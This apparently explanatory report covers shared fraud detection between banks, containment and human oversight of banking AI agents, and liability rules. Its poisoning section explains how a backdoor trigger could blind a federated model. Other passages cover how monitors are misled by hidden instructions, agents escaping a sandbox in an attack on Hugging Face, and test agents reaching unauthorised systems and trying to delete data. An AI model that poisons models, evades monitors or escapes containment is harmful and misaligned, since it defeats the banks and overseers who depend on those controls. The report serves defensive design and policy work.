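Swift, the cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 institutions, ran trials with 13 banks (Swift, 2025). In one, the banks checked information about suspicious accounts with one another in real time. In another, they used federated learning on ten million artificial transactions, and the resulting model was twice as effective at finding known frauds as a model trained on one bank's data.

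Swift's announcement doesn't give the number of false alarms or the underlying detection rates, so doubling could mean a rise from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions. The design included secure aggregation, according to PYMNTS's *Google Cloud and Swift Partner on AI Model Training*. BNY's *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Financial Transactions through Decentralized AI* describes Project AIKYA, a proof of concept in which BNY and J.P. Morgan's Kinexys unit also tried federated learning.

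Singapore already has a system through which banks share information about real customers. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, built COSMIC with six large commercial banks and launched it in April 2024. A law lets one bank share a customer's information with another only if the customer's profile or behaviour shows defined warning signs. Sharing was voluntary at launch and covered the misuse of companies and trade finance, and the financing of weapons proliferation.

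COSMIC has led banks to file more reports of suspicious transactions and close a significant number of accounts, according to Fintech News Singapore. Information from the platform has also helped the authorities identify suspicious networks. These signs are encouraging, but the numbers of reports and closures don't measure accuracy, because some of the closed accounts could have belonged to honest customers. The Monetary Authority plans to add more banks and more types of crime within two years.

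The six mule accounts would probably fall outside COSMIC's original scope because it concentrated on commercial banking. In November 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that five Singapore banks in a separate trial against scams were securely pooling transaction data so that AI models could find patterns no single bank could see. The Business Times' *Singapore unveils national AI missions for finance amid US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that this work will shape a national Scam Detection Utility, and that a study of the utility's design and governance is due to begin in early 2027.

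| Project | What participants share | Data used so far | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Pooled records or changes to a model | Artificial | Real-world trials planned |
| Hertha | A payment system's risk scores | Artificial | Project ongoing |
| Swift's federated model | Changes to a model | Artificial | Trial with real transactions planned |
| COSMIC | Information about customers with red flags | Real | In use and expanding |
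| Singapore's five-bank trial | Pooled transaction data | Real | Trial under way |

The two BIS Innovation Hub entries come from its project pages. *Project Aurora* (2025) announced a second phase with real-world trials, and *Project Hertha* (2025) lists the Central Bank of Chile as a partner.

### Poisoned updates, leaks and uneven data

Federated learning gives every participant some influence over the shared model, so an attacker who controls one bank's computers can damage detection at every bank. Suppose nine honest banks each raise the weight for "money leaves within an hour" by 0.20, and the compromised bank sends a change of −1.80. The average change is zero, so one poisoned update cancels what the other nine banks learned.

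The server could use the median instead, which would still be 0.20. It could also limit every change to 0.30 in either direction, which would leave an average increase of 0.15. But both methods require the server to check or compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The banks would need another safeguard, such as a cryptographic proof that each hidden update stays within the limit.

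A careful attacker could stay within the limit and teach the model to ignore fraud only when a payment carries a certain reference, so ordinary tests would look normal. Criminals might also corrupt the model without breaking into a bank. If they sent many harmless payments through accounts that behave like mule accounts, the bank could train on these as examples of honest behaviour. Each bank should therefore test a new version on its own confirmed frauds before using it, and keep the old version in case it needs to revert.

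Model updates can also leak data. The BIS Innovation Hub warns that an attacker might reconstruct original records from them, and that encrypted personal data may remain traceable to individuals. Secure aggregation protects the separate updates but not the finished model. Differential privacy can protect the finished model, but the protection weakens with repeated use. Ten releases, each with a privacy loss (ε) of 1, can add up to an ε of 10, which allows one record to change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 22,000.

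Differences between banks' data can cause errors even if every participant is honest. Forwarding money quickly might be a strong sign of fraud at a bank with mostly retired customers and normal at one that serves couriers. If the first bank is much larger and the server weights updates by size, the shared model will wrongly flag many of the second bank's customers. Banks may also define fraud differently, with one counting every customer complaint and another only confirmed cases. A bank can adjust the shared model to its own customers, but it first has to measure the model's errors on those customers separately.

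### Who contributes, and who gets shut out

Banks may prefer to use other banks' information without providing their own. Suppose contributing data costs a bank $1 million a year and saves each of ten participating banks $300,000. If all ten contribute, each saves $3 million at a cost of $1 million. But a bank that stops contributing avoids the $1 million cost and loses only the $300,000 its own data saved it. If every bank reasons this way, none will contribute.

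A scheme can require banks to contribute in return for access. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed digital platform for FIs to share information* explains that Singapore's central bank intended from the start to make some sharing on the COSMIC platform mandatory after a voluntary phase. However, a duty to share may encourage banks to report weak suspicions just to protect themselves. The BIS Innovation Hub describes the same problem with reports to the authorities, where banks report too much because they fear penalties.

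Better sharing also makes mistakes more harmful. When one bank wrongly closes an account, the customer can try another, but a shared false flag may lead every bank to refuse them. If banks and the payment system flagged 1% of 1.8 million accounts with the accuracy they achieved together in Hertha, about 9,000 of the 18,000 flags would be against honest customers. Hertha is designed for banks to investigate flags before acting. If they closed each flagged account without investigating, thousands of honest people could lose access to banking.

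Banks also have a financial reason to avoid investigating. According to the BIS Innovation Hub, a director of a major financial institution told a supervisor that one manual review can wipe out the economic benefit of an ordinary customer. Closing the account may be cheaper than finding out whether the suspicion is justified. Banks use the term "de-risking" for ending customer relationships to reduce their exposure to financial crime.

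Banks that share fraud flags can mistake one suspicion for several, as can monitors that see one another's verdicts. If Bank A raises a mistaken flag and Bank B closes an account because of it, Bank A may take the closure as confirmation that the flag was right. To prevent this, every record should identify the observation it is based on, and when Bank A corrects a flag, the correction should reach every bank that relied on that flag.

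Customers may struggle to correct such mistakes because banks have to avoid warning criminals about an investigation. Restrictions can also extend beyond one account. *Measures to Curb Money Mule Activities* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, includes a parliamentary question about limits on suspected mules' access to bank accounts, phone lines and Singpass, the national digital identity. The ministry's *Number of Scam Mules Who Unknowingly Transferred Funds* (2025) includes another about how people under banking restrictions would receive their salaries or government benefits.

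A safer scheme would let a shared flag trigger an investigation or a short hold, but require each bank to find its own grounds before closing an account. It could also guarantee the customer a basic account for receiving wages and paying essential bills during the investigation. This would give criminals a little more time to move money, so the bank would need to strictly limit payments out of the account.

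### What carries over to other agents

If several firms supervised agents together by training a shared detector of suspicious behaviour, each firm might get better at spotting its own bad agents. They would still miss a harmful chain of interactions that ran through all of them, unless they also shared some record of which agent had contacted which.

Hertha also suggests that such a record can be useful without the contents of messages. Its payment system found many illicit accounts from times, amounts, purposes and coded identities. Firms could similarly share when an agent passed on a task, the type of task, and a coded identity for each agent. That would reveal much less than full logs, but the firms would have to test whether it was enough to find the harm they cared about.

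However, payments are easier to follow than influence. Money that leaves one account arrives in another, and an account cannot spend the same $8,000 twice, so a supervisor can trace payments by matching amounts. This does not work for influence, because an agent can send the same false statement to a thousand others, which may reword it or combine it with other information.

Banks also have common account numbers and message formats, and their transactions already pass through common payment systems, whereas agents from different firms may have none of these. The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* reports that Singapore plans to examine common approaches to identity and authority for agents that make payments. Even if these approaches succeed, they would not automatically cover agents that exchange estimates or advice.

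Fraud victims can also notice that their money is gone, and their complaints help banks identify past cases. But the courier who was wrongly refused a loan may never find out that several agents each counted the same uncertainty. Without a complaint or a later check, the lender has no confirmed case to train a detector on.

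## Stopping agents, and the part left to people

A bank can usually take a day to look into doubts about a customer, but it has less time when the doubts are about its own agents, because they keep working while someone reads the alarm. How much harm they do in the meantime depends on which responses the alarm can trigger automatically and which have to wait for a person.

### From an alarm to a blocked action

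Suppose a payments agent requests a $4,000 payment to a new supplier. A gateway holds the request and queries a separate program, which checks the agent's authority and any open alarms. The program returns "allow", "refuse" or "ask a person", and the gateway acts on that result. Security engineers call the program a policy decision point and the gateway a policy enforcement point.

The gateway can block an agent's payments only if the agent has no other route to the payment system, so the gateway should hold the password and the agent should never see it. An alarm then only has to change the decision point's answers. Nobody has to reprogram the agent or rely on its cooperation, which matters if an attacker has tampered with its instructions.

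In ARIA, the architecture proposed by researchers at Santander, an agent may carry out some actions alone, needs approval for others, and may never carry out the rest, whoever approves them. When an alarm goes off, the bank can move actions from the first group to the second without stopping the agent. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues call their sequence of responses graduated containment. For the payments agent, it might look like this:

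1. **Closer monitoring:** The bank checks every payment instead of a sample.
2. **Reduced authority:** The agent's limit falls from $5,000 to $500, and every new payee needs a person's approval.
3. **Isolation:** The agent runs in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its payments have no real effect and investigators can watch it.
4. **Controlled shutdown:** The agent stops, and the bank deals with its unfinished work.

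A bank would not always start at the first step. If an agent is using stolen credentials, the bank should isolate it immediately. Isolation can also fail, as when the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an environment OpenAI had meant to seal.

When several agents cause harm together, it may need to be contained at the links between them. In the courier's case, reducing one agent's authority would be arbitrary, because all three deductions were prudent. The bank could leave the agents running and hold only refusals where the combined deduction exceeds a limit.

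### Five levels of authority

ARIA has five levels of authority:

| Level | How the agent works | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0, supervised | It prepares outputs, including for new or high-stakes decisions | Review every output before it takes effect |
| L1, assisted | It proposes actions and shows its reasoning | Approve each proposal within a set time |
| L2, monitored | It acts alone within tight limits, under real-time monitoring | Handle the cases that reach a limit |
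| L3, delegated | It acts alone within broad limits, in a stable area where it has a long record of compliance | Audit it periodically |
| L4, autonomous | It acts alone, only in well-understood areas with little risk of catastrophe | Review exceptions and audit afterwards |

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues describe the levels as a simplification. A full profile would also cover how much is at stake, whether an action can be undone, how quickly people can step in, and which data and tools the agent uses. The payments agent might be at L3 for the monthly electricity bill and L1 for a new supplier.

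They also warn against reducing a profile to one score. Suppose an agent scores 1 out of 10 for risk on four measures and 10 on its power to make irreversible payments. Its average is 2.8, so it would seem safe. ARIA would treat access to payments as a separate barrier that low scores elsewhere cannot offset.

A person has to approve and document every move up a level. The bank needs evidence from stress tests or simulated attacks, a way to reverse the change, and an expiry date after which the agent must qualify again. If the stakes are high, someone independent also has to validate the change. But a violation, a drift in the whole population's behaviour or repeated contact with a limit can be enough to downgrade or suspend an agent immediately.

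This asymmetry is sensible because a good record is weaker evidence than it looks. If an agent makes 1,000 payments without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At two payments a second, that would mean a violation about every three minutes. A record of small payments is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle large ones.

### What a slow response costs

Suppose 50 agents each take two actions a second, and 1% of those actions are harmful. A person who needs three minutes to notice an alert, open the records and stop the agents would allow 18,000 actions, 180 of them harmful. An automatic control that stops the agents in two seconds would allow 200 actions, two of them harmful.

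The agents also act before the alarm. If the monitor calculates approval rates only every ten minutes, they could take 60,000 actions in that time. Replacing the person with the automatic control would then reduce the total by less than a quarter, from 78,000 to 60,200. The bank would prevent more actions by measuring approval rates more often.

False alarms can also trigger automatic stops, and halting all 50 agents for three minutes delays 18,000 legitimate actions. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues therefore want any field test of ARIA to measure false containment, delays and lost business alongside the violations it prevents.

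The bank could also slow the agents down while a person investigates. At one action each every ten seconds, 50 agents take 900 actions in three minutes. If the alarm was false, slowing them only delays the work. Automatic controls are best suited to steps like this that the bank can easily undo, with a person deciding on the others.

### When stopping an agent causes harm

An agent may be halfway through a task when the bank stops it. Suppose it has taken $1,500 out of a customer's savings account and is about to put the money into her current account to cover the rent. If the bank stops it then, the money is in neither account and the rent payment fails.

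Database engineers avoid this by grouping steps so that either all of them take effect or none do. That is impossible when a step involves another company, so the bank needs to prepare a way to undo each step, such as returning the money to savings. A separate program should undo the steps, because letting a suspect agent finish its own work would give it more time to cause harm.

Someone or something also has to take over the stopped agent's work. Suppose an agent normally makes errors in 2% of cases, and a fault raises this to 4%. If the backup agent makes errors in 6% of cases, switching to it increases errors from 40 to 60 per 1,000 cases. The switch makes sense only if the faulty agent's errors are more serious or likely to get worse.

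Even equally good replacements can be overloaded. If three agents each work at 80% of capacity and the bank stops one, the other two would need to work at 120% of capacity to keep up. Their queues grow, and a monitor that watches for delays may flag them too. If the bank then stops a second agent, the last one has to handle 240% of its capacity.

Containment can also fail when many organizations stop using the same agent at once. Suppose a dozen lenders buy income estimates from the same data company, and all stop using its agent when their monitors detect an error. Each lender has acted prudently, but self-employed applicants may be unable to get a decision anywhere that afternoon. The lenders could prepare by agreeing on a fallback, such as manual review of urgent cases, and testing it while the agent still works. They would also need enough staff to all use it at once.

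### Circuit breakers in financial markets

Stock exchanges already have a way to stop many programs at once. A circuit breaker halts trading automatically when prices move by a set amount, which gives people time to check their information and buyers time to return. A five-second pause helped end the Flash Crash. The United States also has a breaker for the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of 1987. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 usually stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends it for the day.

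A breaker can also speed up a fall. If traders expect a halt after a 7% fall, anyone who wants to sell has a reason to sell at 6%, before the halt locks them in. Economists call this the magnet effect.

In January 2016, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended within half an hour of opening. The authorities then suspended the breaker. Both times, prices fell from the first limit to the second within minutes of trading resuming, which is consistent with the magnet effect. But investors were also worried about China's currency and economy that week, so the breaker cannot explain the whole fall.

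Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, asked in 2026 whether AI needs something similar to the trading halts used on exchanges. An exchange has a price that everyone can see, an operator who can halt trading, and trades that are either complete or not. Most groups of agents lack these advantages. With agents, a gap in loan approvals might take weeks to measure, and a halt could leave thousands of tasks unfinished.

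A circuit breaker for agents is most practical where their actions already pass through one system and harm can be measured quickly. For example, if the volume of payments from agents rose to ten times normal, a payment system could hold new ones for a few minutes and let those already in progress finish. The magnet effect could still occur if agents learned the limit and hurried to pay before the volume reached it.

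### Ten thousand alerts and 99 real cases

A person deciding whether to stop an agent depends on the quality of the alerts. Suppose 100 of a million interactions between agents are harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 1% of the others.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

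Although the monitor is right 99% of the time, fewer than one alert in a hundred is real because harmless interactions far outnumber harmful ones. Reviewing every alert at two minutes each would take about 337 hours.

Catching the last harmful interaction would barely change this workload, but reducing false alarms would cut it substantially. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of harmless interactions, there would be about 100 false alarms, and half of the alerts would identify harmful interactions.

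The bank could also pass the alerts through a second monitor. If the second monitor were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, it would leave 98 real cases and about 100 false alarms. But AI monitors often make the same mistakes. If the second one repeated half of the first one's false alarms, about 5,000 false alarms would remain.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

A reviewer who dismissed all 10,098 alerts without reading them would be right 99% of the time. Reviewers who do read them learn to expect false alerts. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* describes monitoring as the part of supervision that people find hardest to do well for long, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies.

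Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It can lead people to accept a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Suppose an agent makes errors in 5% of loan decisions. An analyst who assessed each file independently might catch 80% of those errors, leaving 1% of decisions wrong. If the analyst saw the agent's recommendation first and caught only 30%, the share of wrong decisions would be 3.5%, but the bank's records would show a human review in both cases.

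A bank can measure this by planting known errors among the cases and counting how many its reviewers catch. It can also have analysts record their own decision on some files before they see the agent's.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear. Suppose an analyst used to decide 1,000 applications a year. If agents take over 98% of them, the analyst decides only 20. Those 20 are likely to be the hardest, and the analyst no longer sees enough ordinary applications to know what is unusual about the hard ones.

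De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues argue that an analyst who hasn't exercised judgement for years cannot meaningfully review a credit agent. ARIA therefore requires banks to measure reviewers' competence before automation, as a baseline for later results. Reviewers must then practise regularly on realistic cases, decide a minimum number of cases themselves and periodically requalify. This takes some of the time the agents were supposed to save. The research proposal doesn't show how much practice is enough.

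### When an agent has to ask

On 15 October 2026, the Financial Stability Board published the final version of its voluntary guidance on AI for financial firms. According to CNA, the Board asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and says more intensive human oversight is critical in higher-risk uses.

TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the June draft already recommended human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above certain thresholds. The draft also matched oversight to how important, risky, autonomous, complex and explainable each use of AI is, and InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) lists the same five factors in the final version. The final guidance strengthens the draft's recommendation on human approval by asking firms to define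 the conditions for it.

The draft suggested that firms could adapt personnel controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this and warns that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. It adds that new tools or prompts can change an agent's actions and capabilities, as PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports. This possibility of change is a good reason to put an expiry date on an agent's authority.

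*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* helps explain why the comparison with employees is misleading. Employees learn what an organisation cares about through training and conversation, so a manager can leave much unsaid. A clerk told to pay all invoices by Friday would still query one that looked forged. With an agent, a person has to state such expectations beforehand, including when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, the person inspects what happened and revises the instructions. The argument is philosophical, and its main example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. Approving each email would defeat the agent's purpose, while looking only at overall patterns could miss a breach of confidence.

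Triggers have to account for the combined actions of several agents. If payments above $5,000 need approval, three agents could each pay $4,000 to the same account, $12,000 in total, without asking anyone. The trigger should therefore be based on the total that the bank's agents send to an account within a set period.

The gateway should enforce the trigger, because an agent may fail to ask when it should. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the final guidance in which a large life insurer found in tests that its agents could be manipulated into trying to reach unauthorised systems, and one tried to delete data files.

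The bank also has to set triggers that its staff can handle. The 50 agents above take 360,000 actions an hour. If 0.1% of these need approval and each approval takes a minute, the bank needs six people working constantly, or 60 if 1% need approval.

### AI monitors and human approval

The limits of human review also shaped the June draft's recommendations on oversight, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. An AI monitor can check all 360,000 actions an hour, respond within seconds and work without getting tired. The bank can also test it on thousands of past cases before relying on it.

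Instructions hidden in agents' messages can mislead a monitor that reads them, and the monitor may miss the same things the agents miss. A person can be deceived too, but can also check outside the system, for example by phoning a supplier to ask whether it really changed its bank details. This is the best argument for human approval, but it applies only when the person has the time and means to find information the monitor doesn't have, so someone who has a minute to approve the same summary the monitor saw adds little.

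The attack on Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised the alarm in time, but staff had let the agents continue after an earlier alert. Letting the monitor hold the agents' actions would have removed that weak point, but it would also have held some harmless work.

A bank could let AI monitors reduce an agent's authority but allow only people to restore it. A mistaken or compromised monitor could then delay work but could not approve a harmful payment. The monitor in the base-rate example would still hold 9,999 harmless interactions per million, so most holds would need to end without a person's involvement. A second check by a fixed rule could release holds on small, reversible actions. Holds on large or irreversible actions should continue until a person responds, even if that takes all night.

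## Who answers for joint outcomes: firms, regulators and the law

A bank can decide who may release a hold on its own agents, but not on other companies' agents. If those agents help to refuse someone a loan, the applicant may struggle to find anyone accountable for it.

### One refusal and three suppliers

Suppose the self-employed courier applies to a lender that buys its decision agent from Company X. For each application, X's agent picks an agent from an online directory to estimate income, and this time it picks Company Y's. Y's agent then picks Company Z's agent to read the courier's bank statements. Z's agent leaves out two deposits it can't classify, Y's agent chooses a low estimate, and X's agent subtracts a safety margin and refuses the loan.

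| Company | Main duty | What its records show | How it could have prevented the refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | Lending law, owed to the courier | The application and the refusal | Hold the refusal until a person checks it |
| X | Contract with the lender | Y's estimate and X's own margin | Ask whether the estimate already allows for uncertainty |
| Y | Contract with X | Z's figures and Y's estimate | Send a range instead of its low end |
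| Z | Contract with Y | The two missing deposits | Flag the deposits as unclassified |

The lender has the clearest duty to the courier, but its records show the least about what caused the refusal. US lenders must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, so the courier might get a letter citing insufficient income. Only Z's log shows the missing deposits, and the courier has probably never heard of Z. If Y counts as a consumer reporting agency under US law, the lender must name Y, and the courier can dispute Y's data. A dispute could restore the missing deposits, but it would not help with the margins of caution, because they contain no false fact to dispute.

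Each company's log also covers only its own systems. Reid and colleagues call this a broken attribution chain. They suggest a shared way to identify agents, a common log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and records that each company signs. A signature makes it hard for a company to give a court a different account later, though it doesn't prove that the entry is true.

### Liability when software picks the supplier

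California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan, in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that this leaves a gap when several companies' agents work together, because each company can still blame another company's software.

Older legal doctrines also fit the case poorly. Product liability law distinguishes the company that assembles a product from those that supply its parts, and it assumes that someone chose the parts in advance. Here, X's software, not a person at X, chose Y's agent partway through an application. A court might still treat X as the assembler because X wrote that software, but the question is open.

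Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, employers answer for what their employees do at work. To apply it to AI agents, a court would have to find someone who authorised the harmful action. The lender authorised X's agent to assess the courier but may not know that Z's agent took part.

The courier could also sue several companies together as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan considers this possible in theory, but a court would need to know what each company contributed, and most systems keep no record of what passed between agents. The post therefore proposes three laws:

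- **Logs:** Every hand-off between agents would create a record of which agent acted, its instructions, its output and its developer.
- **Identity:** Anyone investigating a harm could trace each agent to a developer through a common standard.
- **Allocation:** A statute would settle how developers share liability when no person chose the combination of agents.

The allocation rule affects how much the victim can recover. Suppose the courier loses $12,000, and a court holds X 50% responsible, Y 30% and Z 20%. If liability is proportional and Z is bankrupt, the courier recovers only $9,600. If liability is joint and several, the courier can collect the full $12,000 from X, which then has to seek the others' shares from them. Srinivasan's third option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent bears primary responsibility unless it proves otherwise. X would then have a good reason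 to keep records and vet the directory. X might also restrict the directory to a few large, well-insured suppliers, which would make lenders' decisions more alike.

Even with perfect logs, a negligence claim could fail. In the earlier example of three $150 deductions, correcting just one sometimes made no difference, so each company could truthfully say that the courier would have lost the loan anyway. Courts can relax the usual test of causation in some such cases. But each company could also show that its caution was reasonable, and a negligence claim fails if nobody was careless. Many US states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a refused loan usually causes no other kind.

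The courier would therefore be better off under a rule that held the lender responsible for the result, whichever agent contributed to it. Current rules differ mainly in whether they assign responsibility this way or regulate each system separately.

### European duties for each system

The EU AI Act belongs to the second kind. *AI Agents Under EU Law* explains that the Act regulates AI systems and contains no legal definition of an agent. When an agent is built on another company's language model, the Act regulates both the model and the agent, and their providers have separate duties. The lender that uses the agent has further duties as its deployer. If X, Y and Z each built on a different company's model, the courier's refusal would involve seven organisations.

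The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. X's agent clearly does this, but Z might sell a general document reader and have no high-risk duties. The Act also excludes financial fraud detection systems from the high-risk category, even though a mistaken fraud flag can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with its component suppliers covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This is feasible when an engineer picks a supplier months before launch, but much harder when an agent picks one in the middle of an application, unless X has already signed agreements with every company in the directory.

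Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. A loan officer who could override X's agent might meet all these requirements and still be unable to see the approval gap across the whole process. *Regulating AI Agents* finds these duties ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. It attributes the mismatch to the Act's focus on separate products with stable risks and clearly divided roles.

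*AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the EU AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to start with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A supervisor needs much of the same information to build a dependency graph, so complying with a rule about single systems could also help with joint risks.

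Lenders have time to prepare because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI. These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

### Reporting an incident that no single system caused

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. An incident counts if the system "directly or indirectly" leads to certain harms, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Widespread discrimination in lending might qualify, though a single cautious refusal probably would not.

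A provider must report an incident once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. When several systems cause harm in combination, each provider could check its own records and find no such link. The word "indirectly" in the law lets regulators take a broader view, but only after someone notices the incident.

The European Commission published draft guidance on these reports and consulted on it until 7 November 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether the Commission has adopted one. It is also somewhat unclear how the postponement affects Article 73. The published text still has the August 2026 start date, but the article covers only high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect on lenders until December 2027.

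Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the draft guidance for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by a single system. They want the guidance to cover harm from interactions between agents and harm that builds up over many events. They also want a confidential route for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents, because the draft gives outsiders no structured way to do so.

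The reporting route may be the most useful of these changes. A consumer group that compared refusals at several lenders could notice a pattern that no provider would see. But covering two of the article's main examples, German petrol prices and the Flash Crash, would require a change to the Act, not just better guidance, because neither petrol pricing nor share trading is on its list of high-risk uses.

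### American guidance that leaves agents out

US bank regulators have long expected banks to test and document the models they use. In April 2026 they replaced most of their 2011 guidance with SR 26-2, published in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. One passage comes close to describing the problem of joint outcomes, advising banks to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate", including the risk from interactions between models and from shared data or assumptions.

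However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If X's agent uses a conventional credit-scoring formula as a tool, the guidance covers the formula but not the agent that decides what to do with the score. Banks have to rely on their own risk management for what the guidance excludes. Charles River Associates' *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to request information on generative and agentic AI, so guidance for agents was not imminent.

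The guidance would have limited force even if it covered agents. Regulators expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also defines model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences and focuses on the bank's own losses and bad decisions. A bank that wrongly refuses credit to a courier loses only a little interest income.

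### Fair lending without the effects test

Until July 2026, one American rule applied to the result of a whole lending process. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination in lending, recognised disparate impact (the "effects test") from 1977. A lender could break the law if a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless it could justify the practice.

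A regulator could have started from the final gap in approval rates and asked the lender with two fair stages to defend the process that produced it. The regulator would not have needed to show which stage was at fault.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the disparate impact test from Regulation B in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. Under the new text, using a neutral criterion is illegal only if someone designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to help or harm people on that basis. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the Bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

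An unintended joint outcome therefore falls outside the amended rule almost by definition, because nobody at the lender, X, Y or Z meant to disadvantage anyone. The amendment also gives lenders less reason to look for gaps. Other laws still cover some cases. The Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but that Act applies to mortgages and not to a courier's van loan.

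Courts may yet restore the effects test. Two advocacy groups and two companies sued in Washington in May over the revised rule. The companies, BLDS and SolasAI, help lenders detect bias, so they have a commercial interest in the result. According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the plaintiffs point out that the statute bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected traits, and argue that the Supreme Court has read the same phrase in employment law to cover effects. The CFPB responds that the statute lacks the effects-based wording found in other laws.

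The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027. It predicts an appeal whoever wins and says the Supreme Court may well side with the CFPB. A second group of plaintiffs, including the National Urban League, sued in Massachusetts in October, and The Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026) confirms that the amended rule was still in effect in early November. Perera's *CFPB Says Anti-Bias Rule Rollback Tracks Fair Lending Law* (2026) reports that on 12 November the CFPB was urging the Washington court to uphold the rule.

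### Duties for outcomes in Britain

British rules put more weight on results. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, which took effect in July 2023, requires regulated firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Firms must monitor those outcomes, check whether some groups of customers do worse than others, and deal with the causes. A lender can't meet this duty by showing that each AI agent passed its own test.

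The Equality Act 2010 also prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the firm can't justify it as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Irregular income is not a protected characteristic, so the courier would need to show that the lender's caution disadvantages a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, more than others.

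These duties spare the courier from working out which agent was at fault, but they have limits. Software suppliers that the Authority doesn't regulate are not bound by the Consumer Duty, so the lender has to secure their cooperation by contract. Customers can complain to an ombudsman but cannot sue for a breach of the Duty itself. A good outcome is harder to define in lending than in most services, since refusing a loan that someone can't afford may be the right result. Each lender is responsible only for its own customers, so no firm has a duty to find out how many people are refused by every lender.

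### What bank regulators were asking in October 2026

In October, the three main US bank regulators were questioning banks of all sizes about agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. The regulators asked what limits banks set, how they monitor and approve agents' actions, and whether they can audit agents' decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how a bank can shut an agent down. The regulators were still gathering information and had not told banks what to do.

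Most of these questions are framed as if one bank controls the agents. Supervisors in the euro area went further by asking banks to map their use of AI across their own businesses and outside providers, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in an orderly way. Some banks still had significant gaps. British supervisors were encouraging the largest banks to look at recovery systems entirely separate from their main technology, and planned to work with the industry instead of adding requirements.

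The maps could be more useful combined than separate. To a single bank, Company Y is one supplier among many, but a supervisor with the maps of 50 banks could see that 40 of them depend on Y. Reuters' sources did not mention any plan to combine the maps.

### Four layers of control

Kurshan and colleagues propose a system that would give regulators such a view continuously. Its controls run in four layers:

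| Layer | Who runs it | What it might do in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Controls beside each model | The lender | Stop an agent from deducting for uncertainty twice |
| Firm-level governance | The lender | Compare approval rates across the whole process |
| Regulators' agents | Public authorities | Look for gaps that appear at many lenders |
| Independent audit | Outside auditors | Check that the records and controls are genuine |

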